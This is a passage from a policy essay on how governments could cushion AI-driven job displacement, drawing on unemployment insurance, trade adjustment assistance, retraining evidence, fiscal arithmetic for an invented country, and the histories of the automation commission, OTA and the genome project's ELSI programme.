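The pandemic showed how quickly benefit systems can grow. US unemployment rose from under 4% in February 2020 to almost 15% in April. Congress added $600 a week to every unemployment payment and temporarily covered self-employed and gig workers. It chose a flat sum partly because many states' computers could not calculate a percentage of each person's former wage. As a result, many low-paid workers received more than they had earned in their jobs.

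The money was available within weeks, but state systems were not ready to distribute it. Anthropic describes old systems that could not handle the number of claims, took months to deliver the emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments. *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026), from the workers' rights organisation NELP, treats the pandemic as a recent test of how unemployment insurance would cope with mass displacement. An AI shock would probably arrive more slowly than a lockdown, which would give benefit offices more time, but it would lack the obvious emergency that persuaded Congress to act in March 2020.

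Britain delivered help faster by paying it through employers. The government announced its furlough scheme on March 20, 2020 and opened it for claims a month later. The scheme paid 80% of wages, up to £2,500 a month, and covered nearly nine million jobs at its peak. It worked because the tax authority already had monthly payroll records and most of the jobs still existed. Furlough would not help bookkeepers replaced by software, because they would have no jobs to return to. They would have to rely mainly on Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes. Large numbers of people can be registered for it quickly, but the basic rate for a single adult is only a little over £400 a month, and people with more than £16,000 in savings do not qualify.

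Many countries have much less social protection to expand. Anthropic cites an International Labour Organization estimate that only 52% of the world's population has any.

### Help for workers displaced by trade

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) is the longest American experiment in helping people whose jobs disappear for a particular reason. President Kennedy proposed it in 1962 alongside lower tariffs. Together with unemployment insurance, it could pay workers who lost jobs to imports up to 75% of their former wage for a year, and for another 26 weeks if they were in training.

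To qualify for US trade adjustment assistance, workers at first had to show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss. Officials interpreted this strictly, and in more than six years they received 26 applications and approved none. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and approvals reached nearly 700,000 in 1980. The Reagan administration then cut the payments and judged applications more strictly, and the approval rate fell from 81% to below 15%. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) traces this history up to 2022, when Congress let the programme lapse for new applicants.

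TAA was therefore in poor condition when imports from China surged. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimate that the surge cost the United States as many as two million jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. At those rates, it would have taken about 15 years to cover two million people and more than 40 years to train them, even if nobody else had applied.

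Help for whole communities was even smaller. A fund for places that lost jobs because of the North American Free Trade Agreement received less than $45 million in total, and officials took over three years to write its guidelines and start making payments.

An AI shock could be much larger than the one from China. The American labour force is about 170 million, so displacing 5% of it would put 8.5 million people out of work, 12 times as many as TAA approved in its busiest year. The job losses could also be less concentrated than those from imports, which hurt particular factory towns, because companies everywhere employ clerks and programmers. That might spare some places the collapse of a whole local economy, but it would make the people who needed help harder for officials to find.

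### Does retraining work?

Evaluations of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) reached opposite conclusions, largely because they compared different people over different periods. In 2012 the research firm Mathematica reported on a comparison of participants with other unemployed workers over four years. Participants had almost caught up in employment and earnings, but had not made up for the income they lost while training. Mathematica estimated that the programme produced a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant. The study covered the Great Recession, and Mathematica acknowledged that participants may have differed from the comparison group in ways it could not observe.

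In 2018, the economist Benjamin Hyman avoided that problem by comparing workers whose TAA applications went to lenient government investigators with workers whose applications went to strict ones. Some investigators approved far more applications than others from the same industry, and groups of workers were assigned to them almost at random. Using 20 years of census records, Hyman found that workers who retrained through TAA gave up about $10,000 in income while studying but earned about $50,000 more over ten years. They were also more likely to change industry and to move to places with better jobs. The gains faded over time in states where training was short.

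Hyman's study has the stronger design, and its longer follow-up captures benefits that Mathematica's would have missed. In a review that Anthropic cites, the economists David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber examined more than 200 evaluations and also found that average effects were close to zero at first but larger two to three years after a programme ended. A minister who judged a retraining scheme after a year would probably conclude that it had failed.

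Randomised trials have found larger effects for sectoral training, in which colleges work with employers to prepare people for jobs that are in demand locally. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed several trials and found that earnings rose by roughly 12–34%. These programmes mainly took low-paid workers, so a 50-year-old accountant who has lost a good salary may gain much less. They also screened applicants, and the most promising ones may not be typical of everyone who needs help.

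Sectoral training also costs a lot and takes time to expand. To retrain 1.5 million of its 30 million workers at once in classes of 20, the invented country would need 75,000 instructors, many of whom would have to come from the occupations that were short of staff. Licensing can also slow people down, since about 24% of American workers hold a licence or certificate. If all 1.5 million trained for the same few jobs, many would not find a vacancy.

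Retraining is sometimes the wrong remedy. *No-Regrets Bets* (Fain, 2026) describes a paper in which the policy researcher Rachel Lipson asks why employers are not hiring young people. Young people may lack the right skills, employers and applicants may struggle to find each other, there may be too few junior jobs, or beginners may cost firms more than they contribute. Training helps mainly with a lack of skills, and a hiring subsidy would help if beginners cost too much. Neither would do much if firms no longer needed juniors at any plausible wage.

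#### Wage insurance

Wage insurance temporarily pays displaced workers part of the pay they lose by taking a lower-paid job. If someone goes from £40,000 a year to £30,000 and the insurance covers half the gap, they receive an extra £5,000 a year. TAA offered a version worth up to $10,000 to workers over 50.

The age limit let Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compare workers just above 50 with those just below it. Wage insurance raised the probability of having a job by 8–17% in the two years after displacement, but the effect later faded to zero. It increased earnings by $18,000 over four years, and the government recovered more than it spent. Anthropic notes that Canadian and German studies were less encouraging. The American results also come from a small programme for older workers at a time when other employers were hiring, and wage insurance only helps people who can find another job.

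### What 5% displacement would cost

Governments would lose tax revenue from displaced workers just as those workers began claiming benefits. Individual income taxes, which fall mostly on wages, bring in about half of US federal revenue. Payroll taxes bring in about a third, and the tax on company profits about a tenth. In Britain, income tax and the National Insurance payroll tax together bring in around two-fifths of revenue.

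Suppose AI displaces 5% of workers in an invented country for a full year. The country's economy produces £2 trillion a year, and the 1.5 million displaced workers each earned £36,000 a year. They paid an average of 15% of their wages in income tax and 20% in payroll taxes, and unemployment benefit replaces half their wages.

| Effect over one year | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Lost wages | 1.5 million × £36,000 | £54 billion |
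| Lost income tax | 15% of £54 billion | £8.1 billion |
| Lost payroll tax | 20% of £54 billion | £10.8 billion |
| Benefits | 50% of £54 billion | £27 billion |
| **Total cost to the government** | **£8.1 billion + £10.8 billion + £27 billion** | **£45.9 billion** |

The total is about 2.3% of the country's annual output. A government with good credit could borrow that much for a year, as many do in recessions. If the same people stayed out of work for ten years on the same terms, the cost would reach £459 billion before interest, or 23% of one year's output.

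Benefits could cost far less if they ended early or reached few people. If payments stopped after 26 weeks, they would cost £13.5 billion. If, in addition, only one in four displaced workers received them, they would cost £3.4 billion and replace about a tenth of the £35.1 billion in after-tax pay that the displaced had lost. Low spending on unemployment benefit can therefore mean either that the shock was small or that the system missed most of the people affected.

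The example leaves out several effects. Displaced workers would spend less, which would reduce sales tax revenue and could put other people out of work. Payroll taxes often pay for pensions and unemployment insurance, so those funds would lose revenue first. After the Great Recession, many American states responded to depleted unemployment funds by cutting benefits.

### Can taxes on profits make up the difference?

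Suppose the firms in this example produce as much as before. They save £54 billion in wages and pay a fifth of that, £10.8 billion, to a foreign AI company that owes no tax in the country, so their profits rise by £43.2 billion. With a 25% tax on profits, the government collects an extra £10.8 billion, but it has lost £18.9 billion in income and payroll taxes, which leaves it £8.1 billion short before paying any benefits.

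The basic reason is that this country taxes wages at 35% and profits at 25%. In general, profits replace the lost money without a tax change only if

tₚ × ΔP ≥ t_w × W + B,

where tₚ is the tax rate on profits, ΔP the rise in taxable profits, t_w the tax rate on wages, W the lost wages and B the extra spending on benefits. Without benefits, profits would have to rise by £75.6 billion, or 1.4 times the lost wages. With benefits included, they would have to rise by £183.6 billion.

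Cutting wages alone cannot increase profits enough to make up for the lost taxes, so output would have to grow. If all the extra output went to profits, growth of about 1.6% would replace those taxes, and growth of 7% would also cover the benefits. The productivity gains that AI developers predict could produce such growth, but the gains most economists forecast would take years to do so.

Profits may also yield less tax than the 25% rate suggests. Companies can usually deduct the cost of new equipment, and those buying AI hardware have a lot to deduct. If this reduced the effective rate to 15%, the extra revenue would be only £6.5 billion. International companies can also report profits in countries with lower taxes. If competition forces firms to cut prices, there may be little extra profit to tax, though customers will have more money to spend elsewhere. But governments can also tax dividends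 and capital gains when profits reach shareholders, unless the shareholders are abroad or hold their shares through a pension fund.

The outlook is much better if people find new jobs. Suppose all 1.5 million were in equally well-paid work after six months, while their former employers kept the savings. That year, the government would lose £9.45 billion in wage taxes, collect £10.8 billion more from profits and pay £13.5 billion in benefits. From the second year, it would be better off.

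If people do not find work, the government could tax profits more heavily. A rate of about 44% on the extra £43.2 billion in profits would replace the lost taxes. Paying for the benefits as well would require a rate of 106%, which is impossible, so the government would also need to tax something else, such as consumption, land or wealth. Designing such taxes and collecting them reliably takes time, which is another reason to prepare them before a lasting shock.

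### Automatic triggers

The final report of a task force organised by Nvidia and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) recommends automatic triggers for worker support. SCSP's *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans* also calls for this support to increase with need. Anthropic suggests one set of policies for unemployment of around 5% and a larger set for around 10%. Under Wyden's bill, unemployment benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*).

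Extended Benefits, which dates from 1970, shows how a trigger can fail. Under its basic rule, a state qualifies when the share of insured workers claiming benefits is at least 5% over 13 weeks and at least 20% higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years. If 8% of insured workers lose their jobs but only half of them claim, the share is 4% and the state does not qualify. In a long slump, the comparison with earlier years can end the extra weeks of benefits while people are still out of work, because a share that stays at 6% for three years is no longer 20% above its recent level. States can adopt other triggers, but not all do. The comparison with earlier years would be the most damaging part of the rule if AI caused lasting job losses.

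People understand the unemployment rate and statisticians measure it every month, but governments that rely on it alone can miss even a large shock. If another 6.8 million Americans lost their jobs, the rate would rise from 4.0% to about 8%, still too low to trigger the longest benefits in Wyden's bill. Anthropic recommends also tracking labour force participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of national income.

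Other triggers respond to change instead of a fixed level. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019 that the government send people money when the three-month average of unemployment rises half a percentage point above its low of the past year. Help would start earlier, but the indicator crossed that threshold in July 2024 and no recession followed.

California Policy Lab's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tool Linking AI Exposure to Unemployment Insurance Trends* describes a tracker that sorts the state's unemployment insurance claims by how exposed each claimant's occupation is to AI. As of May 2026, it showed no statewide surge in layoffs from highly exposed occupations. A sudden wave of layoffs among bookkeepers would show up in the tracker sooner than in the national unemployment rate, but the tracker doesn't count people who never claim benefits or never get hired.

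A government could combine indicators, but it would have to trade missed shocks against false alarms. Suppose each of two indicators misses 20% of real shocks and gives a false alarm in 10% of ordinary years, and that these errors are independent. If either indicator can trigger a programme, the government misses 4% of shocks but has a false alarm in 19% of ordinary years. If both must agree, false alarms fall to 1% of ordinary years, but the government misses 36% of shocks. It could sensibly let either indicator trigger cheap steps, such as hiring staff for benefit offices, and require both for expensive ones.

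### Proving that AI caused a job loss

Several proposals would give extra help to people displaced by AI, and Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) is a common model. *Proactively Developing and Assisting the Workforce in the Age of AI* (Lee, Soroushian and colleagues, 2025) is one of the papers that point to it. But if only people displaced by AI qualify, somebody has to determine whether AI caused each job loss.

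Administrators of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) spent much of their effort keeping out workers who had lost jobs for reasons other than trade, and many who qualified waited months or years. AI's role in a layoff would be harder to judge than that of imports, since even honest employers often cannot isolate its effects. New York already asks employers to tick a box on layoff notices if AI was a cause (OnLabor, *How Trade Displacement History Can Prepare for AI Displacement Now*). The answers may be good enough for statistics, but if a benefit depended on them, a worker could lose thousands of dollars because a former employer left the box blank to avoid bad publicity.

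Officials could avoid investigating each case by publishing a list of occupations affected by AI and helping everyone in them who loses a job. Suppose 20,000 bookkeepers lose their jobs in a year, half of them because of AI, and the extra help costs £5,000 each. Helping all of them would cost £100 million, compared with £50 million for only those who lost their jobs because of AI, but nobody would have to wait for an investigation. The government would still have to update the list as AI changed, and people in occupations just outside it would complain, with some justification.

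Equitable Growth also objects on grounds of fairness. It considers it perverse to give a well-paid worker displaced by AI much more generous help than a low-paid worker who loses a job for another reason. It recommends better support for all displaced workers, and extra help for those who face unusual difficulties. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* also favours strengthening unemployment insurance, and warns that Congress would have to keep reauthorising a separate AI programme. This concern is serious because TAA lapsed in 2022.

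Targeted help does have a political advantage. The political scientist Yotam Margalit found that in the 2004 US election, voters punished the governing party more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for other job losses. The effect was larger in areas where the government had refused more applications for TAA. Visible help might similarly reduce anger about AI, but his findings suggest that a programme that turns many people away could increase it.

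### Comparing the proposals

The SCSP–Nvidia package is one of the broadest. For workers, it includes paid entry-level residencies, changes to unemployment insurance, AI-specific adjustment assistance, learning accounts that people keep when they change jobs, and help with moving, according to EconoTimes. It would also create an AI Prosperity Fund, which could draw on existing workforce money or revenue from the AI industry. The task force does not specify the fund's size or how it would raise the money, so it is unclear how large a shock the fund could absorb. *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), from Senator Mark Kelly's office, collects endorsements for his similar trust fund, the AI Horizon Fund.

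Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about AI does not justify failing to help workers today. The organisation's earlier study of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) puts more emphasis than the task force does on helping people whatever the cause of their job loss. It also recommends deadlines for approving claims and automatic eligibility wherever possible. This approach would suit anything from a small shock to a severe recession, because spending rises and falls with the number of people out of work.

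The Brookings Institution, a think tank, has published narrower proposals. Its *Workforce policy for the age of AI* predicts that AI's effects will be uneven and recommends targeted, adaptable policies rather than sweeping intervention. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* sets out a costed scheme to protect workers from disruption by AI. Targeting keeps spending down while displacement is confined to a few occupations. It becomes less useful as more occupations are affected, because officials then spend time deciding whom to exclude when almost everyone qualifies.

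Broader schemes would share AI's gains with people whether or not they had lost a job. The Windfall Trust, a non-profit, collects proposals for dealing with anything from near-term shocks to a permanent loss of labour's economic role (Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*). One well-known idea is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody. In the invented country, paying £1,000 a month to everyone in the labour force would cost £360 billion a year, or 18% of output. The half-pay benefits in the earlier example would cost that much only if 20 million people, two-thirds of the labour force, were out of work.

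A public investment fund could pay for such an income without new taxes each year, but if it could safely pay out 4% a year, it would need to hold £9 trillion, or four and a half times the country's annual output. Anthropic, itself an AI company, proposes individual investment accounts, which the government could partly fund with shares in AI companies. It concedes that the accounts would not cushion displacement in the near term. A £1,000 deposit earning 5% a year would be worth about £1,600 after ten years.

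| Approach | Cost | Speed | Most suitable shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger unemployment insurance | £27 billion a year for 1.5 million people at half pay | Weeks, if states modernise their systems first | Up to a severe recession |
| Wage insurance | Low; it may pay for itself | Months | Moderate, with other jobs available |
| Sectoral retraining | High per person | Two to three years for most benefits | Moderate and limited to certain occupations |
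| SCSP–Nvidia package | Not specified | 12–24 months to design or begin | Moderate, with triggers for expansion |
| Basic income | £360 billion a year at £1,000 a month | Fast, once a payment system exists | Very large and lasting |
| Investment fund or accounts | Depends on the deposits | Decades | Lasting, if the fund starts early |

The amounts in pounds come from the invented country.

The cheapest approaches depend on other jobs being available, while the most expensive would mainly suit a country where few are. Unemployment insurance is useful in most scenarios between these extremes. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* points out that it already exists in all 50 states, whereas a basic income would need new rules and a new delivery system. The Niskanen Center's *We must diversify our workforce bets* would combine stronger benefits with several kinds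 of training, so that the plan would not fail because of one wrong guess about future jobs.

Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to several Democratic presidents, argues in *On AI* (Sperling, 2026) that a basic income accepts permanently higher joblessness, and that governments should aim for full employment instead. This is a good reason to try subsidised jobs and retraining before giving up on work as the main source of income, but it leaves open what people would live on if those policies failed.

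Governments may not know for years whether a shock is temporary. Anthropic warns that some measures that help in a short disruption could do harm in a lasting one, because they tie people's income more closely to employment. A tax credit for firms that keep their staff, for example, could save good jobs during a two-year adjustment but prop up unproductive ones for decades if the shock is lasting. Such a credit could have an end date written into law, so that legislators would have to review the evidence before renewing it.

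## What did earlier government research on technology's social effects achieve?

Three American programmes are the closest precedents for government research on AI's social effects. A commission on automation in the 1960s correctly judged that machines were not causing mass unemployment, but few of its recommendations became law. The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress for more than 20 years and influenced several laws before Congress closed it. The research programme attached to the Human Genome Project contributed to a law against genetic discrimination, though critics thought it had little other effect on policy.

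### The automation commission, 1964–66

US unemployment reached 7.1% in May 1961, after a recession, and many people blamed automation. A *Time* article from February 1961, quoted in the economics blog post *Automation and Job Loss* (Conversable Economist, 2014), reported that machines were starting to eliminate office jobs as well as factory jobs, and that new industries had few openings for unskilled workers. President Johnson asked Congress for a commission in March 1964 (Johnson, *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*), and a Senate subcommittee discussed the idea in July during the *Nation's Manpower Revolution* hearings (1964).

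Congress created the commission in August with *Public Law 88-444* (1964). It asked the members to assess the pace of technological change, identify the industries, occupations and places that would lose jobs over the next ten years, and recommend laws. The members could spend up to $1 million, a little over $10 million in today's prices and about twice what the proposed Economy of the Future Commission would get. They had to report by January 1, 1966, and disband 30 days later.

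Johnson appointed 14 people from outside government to the commission, including the union leader Walter Reuther, the civil rights leader Whitney Young and the economist Robert Solow. Thomas Watson of IBM, whom Johnson appointed after another member died, dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers because IBM sold them. The commission met for two days a month and had a staff of 24, about half of them administrative or clerical. Outside experts wrote most of the supporting studies, which filled 1,787 pages of appendices, according to a review in The New York Review of Books.

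#### What it concluded about automation

In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress rejected both complacency and the idea that machines were about to make paid work obsolete. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by about 2% a year in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War and by 3.2% a year since 1947. The commission considered this increase substantial but not a sharp break with the past.

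Its explanation of unemployment was a matter of arithmetic. Unemployment falls only if

g > p + n − h,

where g is the growth of output, p the growth of output per hour, n the growth of the labour force and h the rate at which average working hours fall. The commission put p at 2.8% once it included government employees, expected n to be 1.9% over the next five years, and estimated h at 0.3–0.4%. Output therefore had to grow by about 4.4% a year just to keep unemployment steady. It had grown by only 2.4% a year from 1953 to 1960, when the labour force was growing more slowly, and unemployment rose. After 1960 it grew by slightly more than 4.5%, and unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.1% by the end of 1965.

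The commission concluded that weak demand, which tax cuts and public spending could correct, determined how many people were out of work and for how long, while technology helped determine who they were. The commission summed up this view as "technology eliminates jobs, not work".

Events supported the commission's judgement about the 1960s. Unemployment had fallen to 3.8% when the report came out, even though factories were still automating. But the members claimed only that, with good policy, demand could keep up with the productivity growth they expected. If AI raised productivity growth to 8% a year, and the labour force and working hours stayed constant, output would also have to grow by 8% a year to keep unemployment from rising.

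The forecast also depended partly on how slowly inventions spread. One study for the commission examined 20 major innovations and found that the average time from basic discovery to commercial product had fallen from 37 years in the early twentieth century to 14 years after the Second World War. The commission inferred that most discoveries that would matter economically within ten years were already in commercial development, where officials could see them. That inference was reasonable in 1966 but would have failed in 2016, because researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and ChatGPT followed five years later.

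The reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought the commission had been so eager for a consensus that it barely discussed the hardest and most important question, how to divide income between workers and the owners of machines. He compared workers to horses. About 20 million horses worked on American farms and roads in 1910, and their number had been rising for as long as anyone had counted them. A commission on horse employment would have extrapolated the trend and recommended increasing demand for horses. Cars and tractors then did the work more cheaply, and no amount of public spending could have saved the horses' jobs. The reviewer did not expect voters to let this happen to people.

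#### What became of the recommendations

The commission's recommendations went much further than its diagnosis seemed to require. *Guaranteed Incomes Plan In U.S* (1966), an Associated Press report in The Press, described a minimum income of $3,000 a year for every family, at a cost of $2 billion to $20 billion. The commission also wanted the government to employ people who could not find other work.

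| Recommendation | What happened |
|---|---|
| A floor under family income | Congress never enacted one for all families |
| Government as employer of last resort | Congress paid for temporary public jobs in the 1970s but guaranteed none |
| Fourteen years of free education | No national law |
| A national computer system matching workers to jobs | Congress ordered one in 1968 |
| Federal control of state employment offices | States still run them |

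Jerry Prout says politicians shelved the proposals because of economic changes and political caution (Prout 2023, *Guaranteed Income? 14th Grade?*, excerpted by the history site Bunk). Congress had created the commission when unemployment was about 5%, but 18 months later officials were worrying about inflation and the cost of the Vietnam War. The chairman, Howard Bowen, wrote in his introduction that the underlying issues were just as urgent as before. Five members, including Reuther and two other union leaders, complained that the report lacked urgency.

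The commission's most plausible success was in job matching. *Public Law 90-636* (1968) directed the Labor Department to match unemployed people with vacancies, using computers as much as possible, and reserved at least 2% of certain training funds for the work. Turner, in *Using Computers to Match Workers and Jobs*, writes that the early systems reflected the recommendations of several advisory bodies, including the commission. But the department had already begun funding studies in four states in the early 1960s, and the law does not mention the commission. Its members probably strengthened a project that officials already wanted. The department released its matching system in 1975, nine years after the commission's report.

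The income floor led to another commission. In January 1968 Johnson appointed a group to study welfare programmes (Johnson 1968, *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Social Security Amendments*), and in November 1969 it proposed a negative income tax, under which the government pays families whose income falls below a set level. According to the abstract of *Heineman Commission Proposal*, an article on that report, the study was set up because the welfare system was discredited and the administration wanted to delay action until after the 1968 election. In 1969 President Nixon proposed a smaller income guarantee for families with children, which the House passed but the Senate did not.

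### The Office of Technology Assessment, 1972–95

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because legislators had to vote on subjects such as supersonic airliners while relying on experts from industry or the president's departments. The office was to give Congress early warning of technology's good and bad effects. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, sat on its governing board. In its final year it had 143 full-time staff and a budget of $21.9 million. It published about 750 studies in all.

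A full assessment usually took between 18 months and two years, cost about $500,000 and went through these steps:

1. A committee chair asked for a study, often together with the committee's senior member from the other party.
2. Staff wrote a proposal, and the board decided whether to approve it.
3. Staff recruited an advisory panel of experts and people with a stake in the subject, such as employers and unions.
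4. They did the research themselves or hired contractors, and held workshops to test the findings.
5. Outside reviewers criticised the draft.
6. The board voted on whether to release the report, without endorsing its contents.

OTA normally set out several policy options, with the likely effects of each, and left the choice to Congress, so both parties could use its work. The political scientist Bruce Bimber argues in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that OTA became neutral because it needed the support of both parties on dozens of committees. An office that answered to only one committee or party could have survived by pleasing it.

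Some of the US Office of Technology Assessment's studies had a visible connection to legislation. In 1983 it reviewed research on lie detectors and found little evidence that they worked for screening job applicants. Congress banned most private employers from using them this way in 1988.

OTA also studied job displacement directly. *Technology and Structural Unemployment* (1986) examined how well retraining and job-search programmes served adults who had lost their jobs, and *Plant Closing* (1986) examined advance notice of layoffs. In 1988, Congress passed a law requiring notice of mass layoffs. Unions had campaigned for such a law since the 1970s, so OTA does not deserve most of the credit, but its reports gave committees already working on the subject evidence that help was more effective when it began before workers left.

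#### Closure and attempts at revival

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and wanted to begin with Congress's own budget. OTA cost only about 1% of that budget, but closing it would eliminate a whole agency. Critics said its reports took too long and duplicated work by other bodies. Some conservatives also resented its sceptical studies of President Reagan's plan for missile defence in space. The office had Republican defenders, and in June 1995 the House voted to continue some of its work, but the final budget provided money only to shut it down. It closed that September.

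Neutrality probably made OTA easier to close, because an agency that gives every side a little help may have no one willing to defend it. Committee staff used its reports constantly, but few voters had heard of it, and no industry or campaign group depended on it.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, took over part of OTA's work. It began trialling technology assessments in 2002 and set up a science and technology team in 2019. GAO has more staff and a more secure position than OTA had. But its auditors traditionally examine whether existing programmes work, and members of Congress do not jointly govern its technology studies as they did OTA's.

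Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen OTA by funding it. Representatives Rush Holt and Mark Takano proposed this several times without success. In 2019 the House Appropriations Committee approved $6 million, but the final budget left the money out. That year the National Academy of Public Administration, which Congress had asked for advice, recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service instead of reviving OTA.

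### The Human Genome Project's social research

James Watson, who led the genome project at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced in 1988 that some of its money would go to research on ethics and social effects. The Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) programme began in 1990. NIH and the Department of Energy, the project's other main funder, set aside 3–5% of their genome budgets for it, and in 1993 Congress required NIH to spend at least 5%. The project cost about $3 billion, so those shares come to $90–150 million, far more than the automation commission had.

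The fixed share protected the social research from annual arguments about its worth, and its budget grew with the science budget. A small staff distributed most of the money as grants to university researchers, who chose their own questions and competed for funding under the usual scientific review. They wrote books, articles and teaching materials on subjects such as privacy, genetic testing and insurance. NIH kept the programme going after the genome project finished in 2003.

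#### The road to a law on genetic discrimination

The clearest policy result concerns genetic discrimination. People feared that insurers would refuse to cover them, or employers to hire them, if a genetic test showed a high risk of disease. That fear could also have stopped people from volunteering for research, which gave geneticists their own reason to want a law against such discrimination.

A working group led by the psychologist Nancy Wexler advised the programme. In 1993 the group's task force on insurance recommended that access to health cover should not depend on genetic information. In 1995 the working group and a national breast cancer initiative published more detailed proposals for legislators. Representative Louise Slaughter introduced a bill that year, and in 1996 Congress restricted the use of genetic information in group health insurance.

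The broader law, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, did not pass until 2008, 13 years after Slaughter's first bill. Only one member of Congress voted against the final version. It covers health insurance and employment, but not life, disability or long-term care insurance. The programme had supplied definitions, legal analysis and people who could explain the problem to Congress. Patients' groups, scientists and Slaughter herself did much of the political work. In 2001 a federal agency sued a railway company that had secretly tested employees' genes, which gave supporters a real case to cite. ELSI research made a good law easier to write, but Congress might well have passed one without it.

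#### Criticism of its influence

Complaints about the programme began early. In 1992 a House committee called for an independent body to review genetic policy, because the programme could fund studies but had no clear way to turn their findings into decisions. Kathi Hanna, who had worked on genetics at OTA, asked in a 1995 paper for the Institute of Medicine whether the programme was "a missed opportunity". Michael Yesley, who had run the Energy Department's share of the programme, was still criticising it in 2008, in *What's ELSI Got to Do with It?*

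The critics said that academics were answering questions that interested other academics, and that no official was waiting to use the results. They also said the programme was badly placed to ask whether parts of the science should proceed, because it belonged to agencies that wanted the genome project to succeed. The working group came closest to giving policy advice, but NIH and the Energy Department replaced it in 1997 after disagreements about its role and independence.

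Defenders can reply that the critics applied the wrong test, because NIH created a grant programme, and grant programmes mostly produce knowledge and trained people. Many of those people later served on hospital ethics committees and government advisory bodies, where their influence is real but very hard to trace. This is a fair defence of the money as research spending, but it is less convincing for a programme that its founders also presented as a way to prevent harm.

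### Nanotechnology and European parliaments

Congress tried a similar approach with nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. A 2003 law required the national research programme to include work on social effects, though it did not reserve a fixed share of the budget for this work. At a hearing that year, the political theorist Langdon Winner told legislators not to create a "Nanoethicist Full Employment Act". He feared that specialists paid from the same budget as the science would come to favour comfortable questions.

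In 2005 the National Science Foundation chose Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara, to host research centres on nanotechnology and society, and funded them for about ten years. Researchers at Arizona State tried to influence decisions inside laboratories instead of in Congress. Social scientists spent months with engineers and asked them why they had chosen a particular material or procedure, and some engineers changed their plans as a result. These changes came sooner than a law would have, but they were small.

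European parliaments set up their own versions of OTA, and most still have them. The British Parliament's office, founded in 1989, is best known for four-page briefings that members can read before a debate. Germany's Bundestag has contracted the work to an outside research institute since 1990, and a parliamentary committee chooses the topics. These offices are much smaller than OTA was, which limits their research but also means that cutting them would save little money.

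Denmark relied more on the public. Its Board of Technology, founded in the 1980s, became known for consensus conferences, in which a panel of ordinary citizens questioned experts and wrote a report for parliament. Other countries widely copied the method. The Danish government still ended the board's public funding in 2011, and the board continued as a private foundation.

### Why some work influenced decisions

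| | Automation commission | OTA | Genome programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for each study | Congress, once | Congressional committees | Mostly the researchers |
| Money | Up to $1 million in total | About $22 million in its last year | 3–5% of the genome budget |
| Policy advice | Recommendations | Options | Left mainly to a working group |
| Best-supported influence | Computerised job matching | Laws on lie detectors and layoff notice | Law on genetic discrimination |
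| End | Disbanded on schedule | Congress withdrew the money | Outlived the genome project |

Timing explains a good deal about how much influence these studies had. The commission reported when unemployment was at its lowest for years, while OTA's studies of layoffs reached committees that were already considering bills. The proposals on genetic discrimination, however, were useful 13 years later because researchers and campaigners were still there to update them. The commission had disbanded and its staff had moved to other jobs by the time unemployment rose again in the 1970s.

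Having a client who needs the answer also seems to matter. OTA could not begin a major study unless a committee wanted it, so at least one group of legislators had a reason to read the result. ELSI researchers usually had no such reader. But a request alone is not enough, because politicians sometimes ask for research to postpone a decision, as they did with the 1968 welfare commission. A better sign that research will be used is that the client has a decision to make by a known date.

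Secure funding helped these programmes survive more than it helped them gain influence. The genome programme, ELSI, had the safest budget, but critics most often accused it of irrelevance. OTA was more useful to legislators but lost all its funding in a single budget. The AIEI has three years of funding, which puts it closer to OTA's position than to ELSI's.

It is harder for research to be both independent and useful. OTA let politicians choose the questions but not dictate the answers, and outside review made interference easier to spot. The commission was free to criticise the government, but its members had to agree. Its businessmen and union leaders could all accept that demand was too low, but they would probably have disagreed about who should own the machines. ELSI researchers were free to reach any conclusion, but they depended on the genome agencies for grants.

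Three cases are far too few to establish any of this. Even if timing, a client, money and independence had no effect, and a coin flip decided whether each was present in each case, any one of them would match the pattern of success and failure one time in eight. The chance that at least one of the four would match is 1 − (7/8)⁴, or 41%. The cases also differ in size, subject and decade, and historians remember them partly because they were unusual.

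Nobody can observe what Congress would have done without the research. The lie-detector ban might have passed anyway, and a recommendation that Congress ignored may have changed how a young official thought about unemployment. Studying OTA's record would be a better test than comparing three institutions. Researchers could record which of its roughly 750 studies arrived before a scheduled vote and which committee requested each one, then check how often each kind was reflected in hearings, bills and budgets. The studies had similar staff, methods and reputation behind them, so differences in their use would be easier to attribute to timing and clients.

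## What should research on AI's social effects study?

Governments most need research on four subjects: how firms put AI's capabilities to use, where displaced workers go, how income shifts between workers and owners of capital, and how schools, courts and families change. Existing research plans cover the economic subjects thoroughly but give institutions much less attention. A careful study of any of these subjects can take longer than the useful life of the AI model it describes.

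### The main research agendas

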